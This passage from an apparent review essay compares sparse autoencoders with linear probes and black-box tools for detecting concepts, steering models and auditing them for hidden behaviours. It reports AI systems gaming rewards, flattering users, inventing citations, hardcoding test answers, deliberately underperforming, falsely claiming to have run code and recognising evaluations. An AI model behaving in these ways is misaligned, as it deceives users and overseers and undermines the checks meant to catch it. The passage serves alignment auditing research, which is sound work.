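| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
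| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Supervised methods detected concepts far better than SAE features with matching labels. But when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a useful feature, but the automatic label was on the wrong one. They acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results.

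Better detection did not lead to better steering, however. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Steering with these features came close to LoRA's performance but did worse than prompting. However, they first removed features that seemed to have little effect on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that the dictionary has a good feature for any concept a user might name. Their method also needs human labels.

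### Google DeepMind lowers its priority for SAEs

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected probes based on a few SAE features to perform better on these new inputs.

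Instead, a linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. Probes using a handful of SAE features did almost as well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe.

The SAEs were also useful in training the linear probe that outperformed them. Their features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which the team removed before the main comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to rely on those differences.

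After this project, the team gave SAE research lower priority. The post says that the team's probing results alone would not have justified the decision. The team also cited other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the lack of convincing successes. It still considered SAEs promising for exploring puzzling model behaviour.

### Known and unknown concepts

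*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that detection and steering tests don't measure what SAEs are good for. In these tests, the researcher supplies the concept. A probe trained on the raw activations then has an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in them. But a probe can't produce a list of concepts that nobody has named.

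One example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and worked out what those features meant. The SAE had learned features for protests, economic inequality and cats, none of which anyone had specified beforehand.

This is good evidence that SAEs can suggest hypotheses about a collection of texts, but weaker evidence that they reveal how a network works, because a feature can describe a pattern in the headlines whether or not a model uses it. Peng and colleagues' other main example, the attribution graphs by Lindsey and colleagues, relates more directly to a model's internals.

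Peng and colleagues presented the argument at ICML 2026 under a shorter title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. The abstract now describes SAEs as "especially powerful" for discovering unknown concepts, up from "powerful" in the earlier version.

A public exchange about the DeepMind results supports part of this distinction. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, regarded the probing experiments as evidence about whether SAEs split activations into clear and complete concepts. Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better to new data. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts.

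Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so the large gap between SAEs and linear probes still counts against SAEs. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE failed to find it. He added that most of the interesting uses of SAEs were in making discoveries and generating hypotheses, which is close to Peng and colleagues' position.

Marks has the better argument about what the experiments can prove. Kantamneni, Nanda and their colleagues likewise concede that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. But Nanda is right that someone who wants to detect harmful intent today should use a linear probe.

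Marks guessed that unknown concepts account for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He saw more value in cases where researchers know the concept but have no data that isolate it. In the biography experiment, for instance, no labelled examples separated gender from profession, but researchers could still remove the gender features by hand.

This case falls between Peng and colleagues' two categories, because the concept is known but nobody can train an ordinary probe for it. But the evidence is not strong. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on the biographies, and another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

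### Games with a hidden target

Auditing games can test searches for unknown targets. The organisers give a model a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can score the result.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others ran a game in which four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Three teams found it: the model was trying to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. This shows that auditors can find a target nobody has described to them, but four teams are too few to rank the tools.

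In the exchange with Nanda, Marks counted the game among the tasks where SAEs had at first seemed the best method but a simpler one also did well. The simpler method was semantic search, which finds passages by meaning. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Auditors can't use semantic search this way without access to the training data.

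Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 target models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 per target.

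| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Generating the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Completing answers with a set opening, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| None, chat only | 35.5 |
| Any of the top three tools without the helper model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
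| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

The top three tools were all black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's activations. SAEs helped little on any type of target. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the better tools that use the model's internals.

The results varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the targets. In the easiest group, tools with access to the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

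SAEs clearly helped with one target, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 when it had SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of the two best black-box tools for this target. The target was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing the tools, so the SAEs' success here may not be typical.

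Black-box tools are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and others, in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

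In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Adding a helper model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once largely solved this problem. This explains much of the difference between the two versions in the table.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found some behaviours that agents with plain chat missed, but overlooked others that those agents usually found.

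The third cause matters most for systematic discovery, because a search can produce a relevant clue that nobody turns into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent nevertheless asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not think to check for this form of cheating.

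The SAE tool's design may also have limited its results. It recorded activations on 50 general prompts, so it would miss any behaviour that did not show up in those activations. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper software may matter less as agents improve.

### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. According to *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), narrow training tends to leave a concept in the activations that has no source in the prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, and an auditor can find the word by checking which concepts are active just before the answer and picking one the conversation hasn't mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so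 no concept looks out of place.

Karvonen and colleagues built a procedure called CHIVE to find natural behaviours and test their causes:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a language model flag behaviour that looks unexpected.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
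4. Have a separate language model judge how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations help predict such results. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Some agents could also use SAEs, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

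None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for agents based on OpenAI's and Google's models, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

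This is the most direct evidence that success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues say that all three kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier auditing games, but *AuditBench* found little benefit from SAEs even with implanted behaviours. For SAEs, the results on natural behaviours therefore confirm a weakness already seen with implanted ones.

The test did not allow activation patching or ablation, because altering the model's internals would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The results therefore provide no evidence about circuit searches that rely on such interventions. The researchers also supplied the possible cause, so the test measured whether tools help an agent judge a hypothesis, whereas Peng and colleagues' claim is about finding one.

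Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller check of that claim on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with the original replies left in Russian. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

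The check covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced the wording. Guessing a cause is also different from knowing which of several guesses is right. Still, the check shows that a discovery made with an interpretability tool may have been possible without it.

CHIVE is a systematic search that found things nobody had specified, but it searched the model's behaviour instead of its components. In another of its finds, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The researchers picked this example by hand. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. The procedure uses a language model to identify unexpected behaviour, so it can miss behaviour that the model classifies as normal.

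### Known behaviours with unknown triggers

An auditor may be able to name a worrying behaviour but not the situation that sets it off. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for this by briefly training a model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They compare the result with ordinary training:

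recovered share = behaviour score after training a share *p* of the weights / behaviour score after training all of them

One test of the method used Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method thus picked out the natural behaviour without using the prompts that trigger it.

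This result favours a middle course, in which a person names a suspected behaviour and a standard procedure tests for it. The method can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to name. It also depends on the share of weights trained, since the model learns nothing if the share is too small and learns every behaviour easily if it is too large. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

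### Use in audits of new models

Developers already use interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check. Karvonen and colleagues cite examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. The questions include whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, and whether it was thinking about how its answer would be graded. They say most of the examples in these cards come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.
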